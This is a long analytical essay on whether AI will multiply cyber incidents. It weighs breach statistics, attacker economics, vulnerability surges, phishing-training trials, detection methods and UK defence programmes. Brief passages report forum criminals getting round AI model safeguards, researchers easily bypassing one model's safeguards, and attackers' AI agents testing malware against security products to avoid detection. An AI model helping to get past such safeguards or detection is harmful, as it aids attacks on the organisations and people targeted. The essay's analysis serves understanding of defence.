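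Verizon's press release made the error easy to make. It stated that 31 per cent of breaches start with vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world", and added in the same paragraph that attackers were using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. The full report also contains a similar figure that is easy to confuse with this one. Exploiting vulnerabilities made up 32 per cent of the techniques for gaining access that Anthropic's banned users sought help with, but that is a share of requests to an AI model, not of breaches.

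Another Verizon web page has "15%" above the words "different attack techniques". The figure should be 15, the median number of techniques for which an attacker sought AI's help. A reader could easily conclude from the percentage that AI was involved in 15 per cent of attacks.

IBM found that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, according to AAP's *IBM Study*, and most of these attacks involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports the figure as one in four of all data breaches, which would also include those that employees cause by accident. AAP's headline gives $6 million as the average cost of an AI-enabled breach, while Security Management gives it as the average for breaches in general.

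Even if IBM's figure is accurate, it implies much slower growth than Raheja described. Security Management reports a 56 per cent increase, so the AI-enabled share of breaches was about 16 per cent a year earlier. If the total number of breaches stayed constant, the number of AI-enabled breaches would have risen 1.56-fold. Some of that rise may come from victims and investigators learning to look for AI.

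### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, used sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

The security executive Ori Segal disagreed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). He argued that the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the attackers benefited more from Binance's use of AI than from their own. Raheja had warned of this danger in his August 2025 podcast.

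The theft counts as one incident, however large the loss. The sum equals about 30 per cent of all online crime losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025.

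## Why cheaper attacks need not produce incidents in proportion

AI can make attacks much cheaper, and some attackers already use it, but Raheja forecast a rise in incidents, not in attempts. The two are related by

incidents = attempts × conversion rate

where the conversion rate is the share of attempts that become incidents. Suppose attackers make a million attempts in one year and one in 10,000 succeeds, which gives 100 incidents. If they make 20 million attempts the next year at the same rate, there will be 2,000 incidents, twenty times as many. If the rate falls to a fifth of its old level, there will be 400, only four times as many.

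The rate can fall that far even if the original attempts succeed as often as before. If the original million still produced 100 incidents, the other 19 million would have produced 300, or about one for every 63,000 attempts. Extra attempts are likely to succeed less often because attackers tend to choose the easiest and most valuable targets first.

The share of attempts that succeed can also rise. In the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, tailored AI messages drew 4.5 times as many clicks as generic ones. If AI made each attempt five times as likely to succeed, attackers would need only four times as many attempts for a twentyfold rise in incidents.

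### Why attackers ignore so many easy targets

Most internet users seem to get through a typical year unharmed, although many have weak defences. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley explain this by the economics of attacking people in large numbers. An attacker targeting one particular person can keep looking for that person's weakest defence, but an attack on a million people has to make money on average, because the attacker pays for every try, including the failures.

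Their example is that knowing a dog's name will occasionally let an attacker into its owner's bank account. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finding one person's dog's name takes five minutes of work at $30 an hour. A million names then cost $2.5 million. If one name in 10,000 opens an account and each account yields $1,000, the attacker takes in $100,000 and loses $2.4 million. Nobody therefore carries out the attack, even though 100 of those people have a serious weakness.

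This argument is weaker in 2026 because an AI agent could do the searching. If it found each name for 5 cents, the million names would cost $50,000 and the attack would make a $50,000 profit. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) distinguishes mass attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims of unusually high value. Agents that research each victim cheaply would remove much of that disadvantage.

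Attackers must also work out who is worth attacking. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) gives an example in which one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everybody else. Few tests are that good, and Herley gives an equivalent figure of about 14.5 for mammograms. In general, the required factor is T/d, where T is the share of attacks that must succeed to cover the costs and d is the share of people worth attacking.

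Cheaper attacks make this much easier. If an attack costs a hundredth as much, the attacker breaks even with one success in 2,000 attacks, and the sign has to be only 5 times as common among profitable targets. Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort", so his argument implies that a large fall in cost should lead to many more attacks.

A rise in attempts does not imply a matching rise in incidents, because attackers who pay less for each attempt can fail more often and still profit. Suppose an attacker can reach 1,000 people with a one in 20 chance each of falling for a scam, and 100,000 people with a one in 2,000 chance each. At the old cost, only the 1,000 are worth attacking, and about 50 of them fall for it. At a hundredth of the cost, the 100,000 are worth attacking too, and they add about 50 more victims. Attempts rise 101-fold but incidents only double, even though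 nobody's defences have improved. Incidents would rise much more if the new targets were as easy to fool as the old ones, as was assumed in the earlier phishing example.

This reasoning applies only to attackers who want money, since spies can operate at a loss. Most attackers want money, but according to Verizon, espionage was a motive in 3 per cent of breaches in finance, 15 per cent in manufacturing and 21 per cent in education.

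### Turning access into money

Stealing a bank password is easier than profiting from it. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that the bank can't reverse. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before later ones start to bounce, and Herley concludes that recruiting mules limits the business. A gang with 100 mules can empty about 200 accounts at most, whether it has stolen 1,000 passwords or 20,000.

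This limits losses more directly than it limits incidents, because a stolen password arguably counts as an incident under Verizon's definition even if the thief never takes any money. But in the long run, thieves have little reason to steal passwords that nobody can use.

Ransomware gangs have less need for mules, because victims usually pay them directly in cryptocurrency. But somebody has to persuade each victim to pay, and most of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data didn't pay. The median payment also fell by about 7 per cent in a year. If a gang can handle only ten negotiations at a time, breaking into 200 companies at once may earn it little more than breaking into ten. A language model could plausibly take over much of the negotiating, since most of it is writing messages. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many negotiations a gang can handle, so it is hard to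 know how much this limit matters.

So far, criminals seem to discuss AI much less for getting paid than for hacking. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web discussion forum, up to January 2026. A search of about 373,000 posts and comments for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake" found 1,102 that mentioned AI. Of these, 682 were in the hacking community, 5 in the money laundering community and 3 in the community about defrauding banks. The laundering community is small, but if its members had mentioned AI as often as the hackers did, the search would have found about 117 mentions there instead of 5.

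Mentions are an imperfect measure of use, partly because a successful launderer may prefer to say nothing. Still, 72 per cent of the users took part in only one stage of fraud, so a tool that helps hackers work faster doesn't automatically help the people who move the money.

In the Dread data, AI came up about 20 times as often per month after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as before it. CERT-In's count of Indian incidents only about doubled between 2022 and 2025. Criminals' interest in a technology can evidently grow much faster than the number of incidents.

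### How criminals on open forums use AI

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked at a wider range of forums, using an archive kept by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They collected almost 98,000 discussions containing AI-related terms from November 2022 to December 2025 and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. They later added a sample running to July 2026. They found plenty of interest in AI but no evidence that it had caused major structural disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime.

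Their main explanation is that writing code was not what held most criminals back. Beginners could already get ready-made scripts, which they found more useful than AI coding tools. Skilled forum members used AI to save time on ordinary programming. From January 2026, members adopted Claude on a large scale, again mostly for generic code. Some announced projects they had finished with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from them.

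Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents to run networks of hijacked computers, spread malware or cash out, and they could not find anyone selling such services. This fits the Dread data and suggests that by mid-2026 agents had not yet replaced the scarce labour in ordinary cybercrime.

Where AI did increase volume, returns per attempt often fell. People who ran spam websites for advertising money used AI to produce more pages because each page was earning less, although many of these sites would not count as cyber incidents. Romance scammers believed that potential victims had become warier of automated messages, and that some were turning to chatbots for company instead.

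The forum members also had trouble with the safeguards on AI models. After late 2024, ways around them often stopped working within a week. The safeguards may be less of an obstacle now, since Fasano and colleagues easily got past those of GLM-5.3.

The study covers forums anybody can join, so it could easily miss closed gangs and state groups. The agent-run break-ins that Unit 42 investigated in the autumn of 2026 show that some attackers were well ahead of the forums. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI tools worked very well, guides and services would have appeared on the forums by now. This argument is persuasive for methods people want to sell, but a gang with a very profitable method has good reason to keep it secret. The study is therefore strong evidence about ordinary cybercriminals but not about the most capable ones.

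### Filters and repeat victims

Mass attacks are also easy to notice. Herley points out that an attacker who reaches millions of people alerts defenders and attracts competitors. If a mail provider learns to recognise a phishing message after 50,000 copies and blocks the rest, for example, the attacker gains nothing by sending 20 million copies instead of one million.

Generative AI weakens this sort of filter because it can word every message differently. Hughes and colleagues found good evidence that forum members use AI to hide the signs of automation that defenders look for, although doing it well still takes a lot of work. If every message looks new, the provider has to rely on other clues, such as the sender's address or the link.

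Attackers can also run out of new victims. Suppose 10,000 companies share a weakness and attackers pick among them at random. With *k* break-ins among *M* companies, the expected number of different victims is about *M*(1 − e^(−*k*/*M*)). A twentyfold rise in break-ins, from 2,000 to 40,000, would then increase the number of victims only 5.4-fold, from about 1,800 to about 9,800. In practice, many companies would repair the weakness after the first break-in, so most repeat attacks would fail. This limit matters less if AI keeps finding new weaknesses or makes smaller companies worth attacking.

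### How quickly organisations repair known flaws

The slow pace of repairs is the best evidence that cheaper attacks could lead to many more incidents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Verizon found that organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of these in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organisation had 50 per cent more of these vulnerabilities to repair.

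Defenders may have been doing at least as much work as before. An organisation that repaired 38 per cent of 100 listed vulnerabilities in the earlier year would have fixed 38. If it had 150 the next year and repaired 26 per cent, it would have fixed 39, but the number left open would have risen from 62 to 111. This calculation is rough because it combines an overall share with a median, but it suggests that the heavier workload explains most of the decline in the repair rate.

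Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) adds that for nearly every type of product, more than half of the affected systems remained unrepaired. Tenable supplied data for this part of Verizon's report and sells software for managing security weaknesses, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

Attackers exploit flaws much faster than companies repair them. According to the NCSC, the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has shrunk to days, and AI will almost certainly shorten it further. But extra speed matters less when repairs already take six weeks. A company that finishes its repair on day 43 is exposed for 38 days if attackers start on day 5, and for 42 days if they start on day 1, which is only about a tenth longer. Cheaper exploits could make a bigger difference by letting attackers use flaws that they would previously have ignored.

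### The surge in discovered vulnerabilities

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AI systems began to find flaws faster than companies and governments could fix them, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Vulnerability disclosures for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. If the supply of known flaws were the main limit on attackers, exploitation should have risen about as fast.

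The table compares the discovery of vulnerabilities with their exploitation. Google's figures come from Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. The others come from Talos, Cisco's security research unit, as reported by Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, and Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Where Talos gives only a percentage change, the table sets the earlier count to 100.

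| Count | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft advisories per month (Talos) | About 100, before June 2026 | 1,415, October 2026 | About 14 times |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed per month (Google) | 5,045, January 2026 | 10,740, August 2026 | 2.13 times |
| Published vulnerabilities, year on year (Talos) | 100 | 205 | 2.05 times |
| Additions to CISA's catalogue, year on year (Talos) | 100 | 137 | 1.37 times |
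| Different vulnerabilities exploited (Google) | 127, all of 2025 | 141, January–August 2026 | 1.67 times, at an annual rate |

Exploitation rose less than discovery on most of these figures. This agrees with British officials' account in early November, when Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a "corresponding rise in exploitation". *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives a higher figure from Google for the growth in exploitation, almost 100 per cent, perhaps because Google compared the same months of both years. On that figure, exploitation grew nearly as fast as disclosures, but it still only roughly doubled.

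On Talos's figures, the share of published flaws that attackers went on to exploit fell by about a third. But the published total can grow without anybody finding more flaws, because more organisations can now issue the official identifiers for vulnerabilities. For that reason, Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both published and exploited flaws, does not divide one count by the other. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also attributes part of the rise in published flaws to changes in reporting. The number of incidents also depends on how widely attackers use each flaw, since they can use one against a single company or against thousands.

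Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that Google found AI-discovered flaws were more likely than others to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. But in July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had used only about 1% of the AI-discovered flaws.

Delay may explain part of the gap. On the day Microsoft released its October fixes, Talos reported that attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415 flaws, so that figure leaves out attackers who study a fix to work out the flaw behind it. According to Greig, Google attributed the 2026 rise in exploitation to the rapid use of high-risk exploits rather than a flood of flaws unknown to the software's makers, and thought attackers might be using AI to analyse fixes. But delay becomes a weaker explanation as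 the months pass, because Microsoft's numbers had jumped by June and attackers can now exploit a new flaw within days.

Attackers may also be exploiting flaws without anyone noticing. For this to explain the whole gap in Talos's figures, CISA's catalogue would have to be missing about a third of the exploited flaws it would have listed a year earlier. That could happen if investigators are overwhelmed, but there is no direct evidence of it.

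A simpler explanation is that defenders found many of the flaws first. Microsoft normally issues fixes with its advisories, so a record number of advisories also means a record number of fixes. Martin reported that the NCSC believes the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they control their own systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The agency added that defenders could still waste this advantage.

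A fix protects only those who install it, and Verizon's repair data end before the surge began. According to Hendrix and Faler, Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair the flaws Mythos had found, which few companies could afford to do. They also describe a series of outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations, which suggests that hurried repairs were causing failures. Under a loose definition, such an outage could count as a cyber incident caused by AI even though no attacker was involved.

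Even before 2026, many attackers probably had more software flaws available than they could use. In the first week of September, decoy systems were still recording attempts to exploit vulnerabilities from 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to Zero Day Clock. An attacker who can still break into companies through a flaw from 2018 but is short of money mules gains little from tens of thousands of new flaws.

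Early discovery by defenders and the attackers' other bottlenecks probably explain more of the gap than delay or poor detection, but that could change. Hinton reported that Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. Organisations that install the fixes would then have fewer flaws for attackers to find. At organisations that don't, attackers could choose from a much longer list of published flaws and use AI to turn them into working exploits with little effort.

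## The defences Raheja recommends and the evidence for them

Raheja's advice in Rediff is largely about attacks that repairing flaws does not stop, such as an intruder using a stolen password or a fraudster persuading an employee to make a payment. He recommended user awareness, threat modelling, technical controls at several levels, and detection that is tailored to each company and based on behaviour as well as rules. He thought awareness was efficient and cheap but becoming less effective. The largest trials suggest that the usual training had little effect to begin with.

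### User awareness

Companies mostly teach security awareness through annual courses and embedded training. In embedded training, a company sends its employees fake phishing emails and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues examined both at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups, and each employee received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups got different kinds of lesson after clicking, while the control group saw only an error page.

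On average across the trial's ten emails, about 13.8 per cent of the control group clicked, compared with 12 per cent of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to protect a company. If an attacker writes to 20 employees who decide independently, training lowers the chance that at least one clicks from about 95 to 92 per cent.

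The choice of email mattered far more than the training did. The table gives results for six of the ten emails, with a simple average for the four trained groups.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login to an account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
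| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

These results partly support Raheja's view that awareness works less well against better attacks. Training cut clicks on the account login email by two-thirds but made almost no difference to the vacation email, the most persuasive of the ten. But the pattern isn't consistent, because training also failed to help with the Outlook email, which fooled hardly anyone. A trial from 2023 also can't show whether training has become less effective since then. Still, if AI lets attackers send emails as persuasive as the vacation one every time, clicks will rise by much more than this training reduced them.

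The annual course had no detectable effect. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. If we assume the course takes half an hour, 19,789 employees spend about 9,900 hours a year on it, roughly the working time of five people. The course takes little of each employee's time, but it isn't clearly an efficient use of that time.

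Embedded training reaches few people at a time, because only those who click see the lesson. About a tenth of employees clicked in a typical round, although 56 per cent clicked at least once over the eight months. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent.

Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click later than those who were given one but didn't finish it. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because employees who finished a lesson on an ordinary web page showed no such improvement. But the interactive lesson required an answer to every question, so finishing it was probably a better sign of carefulness. Even if every employee gained the full benefit, about 10 per cent would still click on an average email.

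Several earlier studies found larger benefits. Many took place in laboratories, where volunteers concentrated on the material, in one case for 15 minutes. Some workplace studies found that clicks fell over time but had no control group, so the later emails may have been easier to recognise. A study of 7,089 Korean organisations linked more time spent on training to fewer security incidents. Incidents are closer to Raheja's subject than clicks are, but organisations that invest more in training probably invest more in other defences too.

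Lain and colleagues' *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) had reached a more negative result. It followed 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that those given embedded training were more likely to fall for later fake emails than those given none. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a benefit, but it came from the periodic reminder that phishing exists, not from the content of the lessons. Reminders cost almost nothing, so Raheja's description of awareness as cheap and efficient fits reminders better than courses.

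The 2021 study also found more promise in having alert employees report suspicious messages. A single report can warn the whole company, whereas preventing every click requires everybody to be careful. If each of 20 recipients has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a phishing email, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will. The report helps only if the security team acts before somebody else gives up a password.

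### Threat modelling and layers of control

A threat model sets out what an attacker might want from a company, the steps they would take to get it and the controls that could interrupt each step. Raheja's version starts with understanding how transactions work and how people use the network, their desktops and each application.

In August 2025, Raheja described a payment fraud that used a deepfake video call. A company that had mapped its payment process would notice that one employee deceived by such a call could send the money. It could then require a second person's approval and a call to a number already on file, neither of which depends on anyone recognising the deepfake.

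Raheja wanted threat modelling for "all such possible incidents", but no company can model them all. Companies have to rank threats, and they may rank one low because the attack would take too much work. AI reduces that work, so a threat model from 2024 may now leave out attacks that have become worthwhile for attackers. The value of threat modelling is also hard to measure, because it prevents nothing until the company adds the controls it identifies.

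Raheja's "multi-level" controls are useful because an attacker has to get past all of them. If a mail filter, a second login check and limits on what an account can open each stopped 90 per cent of the attacks that reached them, one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. If attempts rose twentyfold, a fourth layer that stopped 95 per cent of the remaining attacks would bring incidents back to their old level.

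This arithmetic assumes that the layers fail independently, but they often don't. An intruder with an administrator's account may be able to switch off several at once. More than half of the banned account holders in Anthropic's study had asked for help disabling defences.

Some attackers who use AI still depend on a basic layer of defence being missing. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes a February 2026 attack in which someone with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to get into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check. A second check could have stopped an intruder who had only the password.

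### A stolen login under rules and behavioural detection

A rules-based detector raises an alert when activity meets a preset condition, such as five wrong passwords in ten minutes. A behavioural detector compares activity with a record of what is normal for an account, device or company.

Suppose a thief buys the password of an accountant at an Indian company. The accountant works from nine to six, always uses the same laptop and opens about 40 files a day. The company has rules against repeated wrong passwords and foreign logins, but no second login check.

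| What the thief does | Rules-based detector | Behavioural detector |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the correct password | No alert, as there were no wrong attempts | Nothing unusual |
| Connects through a rented server in Mumbai | No alert, as the login comes from India | Unusual, as the device is new |
| Logs in at 2 a.m. | No alert, as no rule covers working hours | Unusual for this accountant |
| Opens 900 files in ten minutes | No alert, as the account has permission | Extremely unusual, so it raises an alert |

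The company could add a rule against night-time logins, but it would get an alert about every employee who works late. Rules remain useful for activity that is always suspicious, and their alerts are easy to explain.

Behavioural detection can miss thefts and raise false alarms. A patient thief who opened 40 files a day during office hours might go unnoticed, while the real accountant could set off an alarm by working through the night before a deadline. The detector would also treat the theft as normal if the thief was already using the account when it learned the account's usual activity.

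An attacker who uses AI agents gives up more by working slowly than one who doesn't. The agents that Dekel and Fakterman tracked used standard tools, which a list of known malware may not catch, but their speed made them stand out. An agent that imitates an accountant's pace is harder to notice but loses much of that speed, although the attacker could still run many slow agents at once.

Raheja's advice to customise detections has a similar logic, because attackers can obtain common security products and practise against them. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which attackers had several AI agents test malicious code against different products and look for ways to avoid detection. Attackers would find it much harder to practise against one company's private record of how its accountants work. Building that record takes the "time and investment" Raheja mentioned, which small companies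 may not have.

### Evidence from AI-written malware

Unit 42's August 2026 analysis supports behavioural detection but also advertises Palo Alto Networks' tools for it. All 12 AI-related samples that McBroom found on customers' computers set off alerts, and none required a new detection method.

Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that its developers probably wrote partly with a language model. They produced all seven within six days. A rule that recognises one exact file would need updating for each version, but the versions took similar actions, such as disabling Windows' built-in antivirus program and deleting backup copies. A detector that looks for those actions can catch a new version without an update.

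Another sample, a malicious installer disguised as a recipe app, shows how one layer can catch what another misses. It had a valid digital signature, so checks of the file alone raised no alarm. Behavioural analysis then found that the signer was rare among the organisation's computers and that the contents appeared to be compressed or encrypted. A sandbox test confirmed that the file was malicious. The check for a rare signer is a simple example of detection tailored to one company, since the same signer might be common elsewhere.

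The evidence is limited and older than its publication date. McBroom's data from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, so they predate Raheja's forecast and the agent-run break-ins of 2026.

Detecting all 12 samples is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the samples came from only five malware families. A product that missed a third of all families would still catch all five about 13 per cent of the time.

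### False alarms and extra staff

Suppose a company has 100,000 logins a day, ten of them by thieves. Its behavioural detector flags all ten, but also flags one in every 1,000 legitimate logins. The security team gets about 110 alerts a day, about 100 of them false, and has just enough staff to check them all.

If thieves' logins rise twentyfold, to 200 a day, the detector raises about 300 alerts. A team that can still check only 110, chosen at random, will find about 73 of the thieves' logins and miss about 127, having missed none before. Overloading defenders could therefore raise the share of attempts that become incidents as volume grows, even though that share usually falls as attackers move on to harder targets.

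In this example the company would need 2.7 times as many analysts, not twenty times as many, because the number of legitimate logins and the false alarms they cause would stay the same. The workload would grow more if the company also used its own AI agents, since their unfamiliar activity could cause false alarms too. HPE logs 3.5 billion events a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged one event in a million would raise 3,500 false alarms a day.

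Software can reduce the workload by grouping related alerts. The recipe installer set off more than 9,600 alerts across more than 50 organisations. Checking each alert separately for ten minutes would take 1,600 hours, but assessing the file once can resolve them all.

Raheja's remark that extra staff alone cannot solve the problem is persuasive mainly because AI agents can act faster than analysts can respond. Hiring shortens the queue of alerts, but an analyst still needs time to examine each one. An agent working at the median pace Unit 42 observed could issue more than 400 commands in ten minutes. Software that locks suspicious accounts automatically can respond faster, but in the example it would lock out 100 innocent employees every day.

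### Project DROMOS and Cyber Shield

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists three uses of AI for defenders: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The British government's most specific published results are on hardening.

Those results come from Project DROMOS, which uses AI to search government software for flaws. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to parliament, the minister for AI reported that two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (stores of a program's source code) at 18 departments, or about 2.5 per repository (Narayan, 2026). In June, Muncaster (2026) reported an earlier total of more than 400 in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*.

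*AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reported that the government had fixed all the critical flaws and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 1,352 flaws. One of them could have let an outsider run malicious code on a government service. The government has not published a breakdown by severity, so most of the flaws could be minor.

DROMOS is good evidence that AI can find real flaws in government software before attackers use them. It does not show how many incidents were prevented, because attackers might never have found or used most of these flaws. It also does not cover every weakness. In late November, the Department for Work and Pensions took systems offline as a precaution after a cyberattack that may have involved AI tools. The government has allocated another £24 million to expand DROMOS.

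Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents, has no published results yet. Martin reported that its first phase has £60 million and will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC will provide the platform and threat information, while security companies and open-source developers will build the agents. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes "red" and "blue" agents (terms that usually mean simulated attackers and defenders) and a later phase of automatic repairs. The NCSC also plans a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

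Agents that block attacks by themselves could worsen the false alarm problem, since a mistake in a shared agent might disrupt many organisations at once. Requiring human approval for consequential actions, one of the policy options in GAO's assessment, would reduce that danger but slow the response. GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating generative AI's offensive or defensive abilities, which will make it hard to judge whether Cyber Shield works.

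### Whether attackers or defenders gain

The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control the systems under attack. The accountant's employer, for example, can decide that no account may open 900 files in ten minutes, and the thief has to work within that limit. DROMOS is another example, since a government can give an AI model source code that outsiders may not be able to see. But the NCSC says the advantage depends on "clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption".

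*Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Unit 42's leaders said in August 2026 that the balance had already shifted to attackers. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, argued that companies had spent years building defences against slower attacks and could not detect or respond to faster ones in time. His evidence included Unit 42's tests of advanced models and a break-in at a customer that took less than ten hours. In April, Unit 42 had expected attackers to have abilities like those of Claude Mythos within a year, and Rubin said the first signs of this had appeared after five months.

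This was a change of view from an earlier article, in which Unit 42 wrote that it had not seen a "meaningful shift in capabilities" from AI-enabled attacks. Rubin spoke a day after McBroom published the conclusion that existing defences catch AI-written malware. The two positions are compatible, because McBroom studied malicious files from 2025 or earlier, while Rubin was talking about agents that can move through a network with stolen passwords and ordinary tools. But both suit a company that sells defences, since customers are more likely to buy if they feel unprepared and believe the products work.

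The NCSC has its own reason to stress both danger and opportunity, as it is asking organisations to invest and is building Cyber Shield. Its position is closer to Unit 42's than the word "advantage" suggests. The NCSC has warned that frontier AI could shift the balance towards attackers, according to Futurescot, a Scottish technology news site. In December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

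Much of the disagreement arises because the NCSC is considering what defenders could do with control of their own systems, while Rubin is considering what most of them have done so far. The NCSC found that even state-linked attackers often got in through flaws that already had a fix. Rubin's claim is therefore plausible for organisations that are slow to fix flaws and have few layers of control, but a single break-in and a company's private tests are weak evidence about the overall balance between attackers and defenders.

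A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if AI lets attackers and defenders find flaws equally well, the advantage will shift to areas where people still make a difference, such as niche skills and insider threats. The false remote workers Raheja described in 2025 are such insiders, and finding flaws better would do little to stop an administrator who already has legitimate access.

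Attackers can also gain overall while many defenders become safer. Suppose two groups of companies each have 50 incidents a year. If the first group adopts AI defences and halves its incidents, while the second group's incidents quadruple, the total rises from 100 to 225.

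## What a twentyfold rise would take, and the counts since February 2026

Any incident count that was on course to rise twentyfold within a year of Raheja's forecast would have reached about seven times its February level by October 2026. October was an exceptionally busy month for the companies that investigate break-ins, yet the median rise among the 13 companies with growth figures was about 1.7-fold. The forecast year doesn't end until February 2027, but nearly all of the predicted rise would have to come in its last few months.

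### The growth it would take

If Raheja meant that incidents would arrive twenty times as fast at the end of the year as at the start, the rate would have to grow by about 28 per cent a month (*r*¹² = 20, where *r* is the monthly growth factor).

It takes faster growth to make the whole year's total twenty times the previous year's, because the quiet early months hold the total down. If there were 100 incidents in every month of the previous year, its total was 1,200 and the new year needs 24,000:

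100 × (*r* + *r*² + … + *r*¹²) = 24,000

The solution is about 1.43, so incidents would grow by about 43 per cent a month. There would be 143 incidents in the first month, about 1,750 in the eighth and about 7,300 in the twelfth. More than three-quarters of the year's incidents would fall in the last four months.

This is a reason not to dismiss the forecast just because the first half of 2026 looked ordinary. But even on the slower path, incidents in October would be 7.4 times as frequent as in February, a rise that no official agency or large security company could easily overlook.

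Real growth might not be this smooth. Incidents could stay level for months and then jump when a new tool spreads among criminals, but a later jump would have to be larger to meet the forecast.

### Official counts and leak sites

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recorded 1,371 cyber incidents from July to September 2026, more than in any earlier quarter. Martin (2026), in *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*, wrote that experts consider the ICO's counts the best available measure, although they include only incidents that organisations discover and report. The figures are provisional, but the final counts rarely differ much.

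Martin does not give the figure for the same quarter of 2025, but other figures in the article limit how large the rise could have been. For 1,371 to be a twentyfold rise, the ICO would need to have recorded only about 69 cyber incidents in that quarter. It received 620 reports of ransomware alone in 2025, or about 155 a quarter. Even if ransomware had been the only kind of cyber incident, the rise over an average quarter would be less than ninefold. The actual rise must be far smaller, because ransomware made up only 7 per cent of cyber incidents in the record quarter.

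The table gives the growth factors that can be calculated from official counts and from leak sites, where extortion gangs name their victims to pressure them. The leak-site figures come from the security company Sophos, as Martin reported them. The New Zealand figures come from NCSC NZ's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026).

| Count | Periods compared | Earlier | Later | Growth |
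|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO, cyber incidents in four large sectors | April–June and July–September 2026 | 495 | 676 | 1.37 times |
| ICO, ransomware | 2025 and January–September 2026, at an annual rate | 620 | 428 | 0.69 times |
| Leak sites, new victims worldwide | October 2025 and October 2026 | – | Over 1,200 | About 1.65 times |
| Leak sites, British victims | 2025 and 2026 so far | – | About 350 | About 1.5 times |
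| New Zealand, incidents needing specialist support | October–December 2025 and January–March 2026 | 90 | 77 | 0.86 times |

The four sectors in the first row are retail and manufacturing, charities, technology and telecommunications, and education. Growth of 28 per cent a month would more than double a count each quarter, so even the ICO's record quarter was well below the required pace. Reports from charities nearly doubled, from 79 to 145. A break-in at one supplier that serves many charities could have caused this rise, but the cause is unknown.

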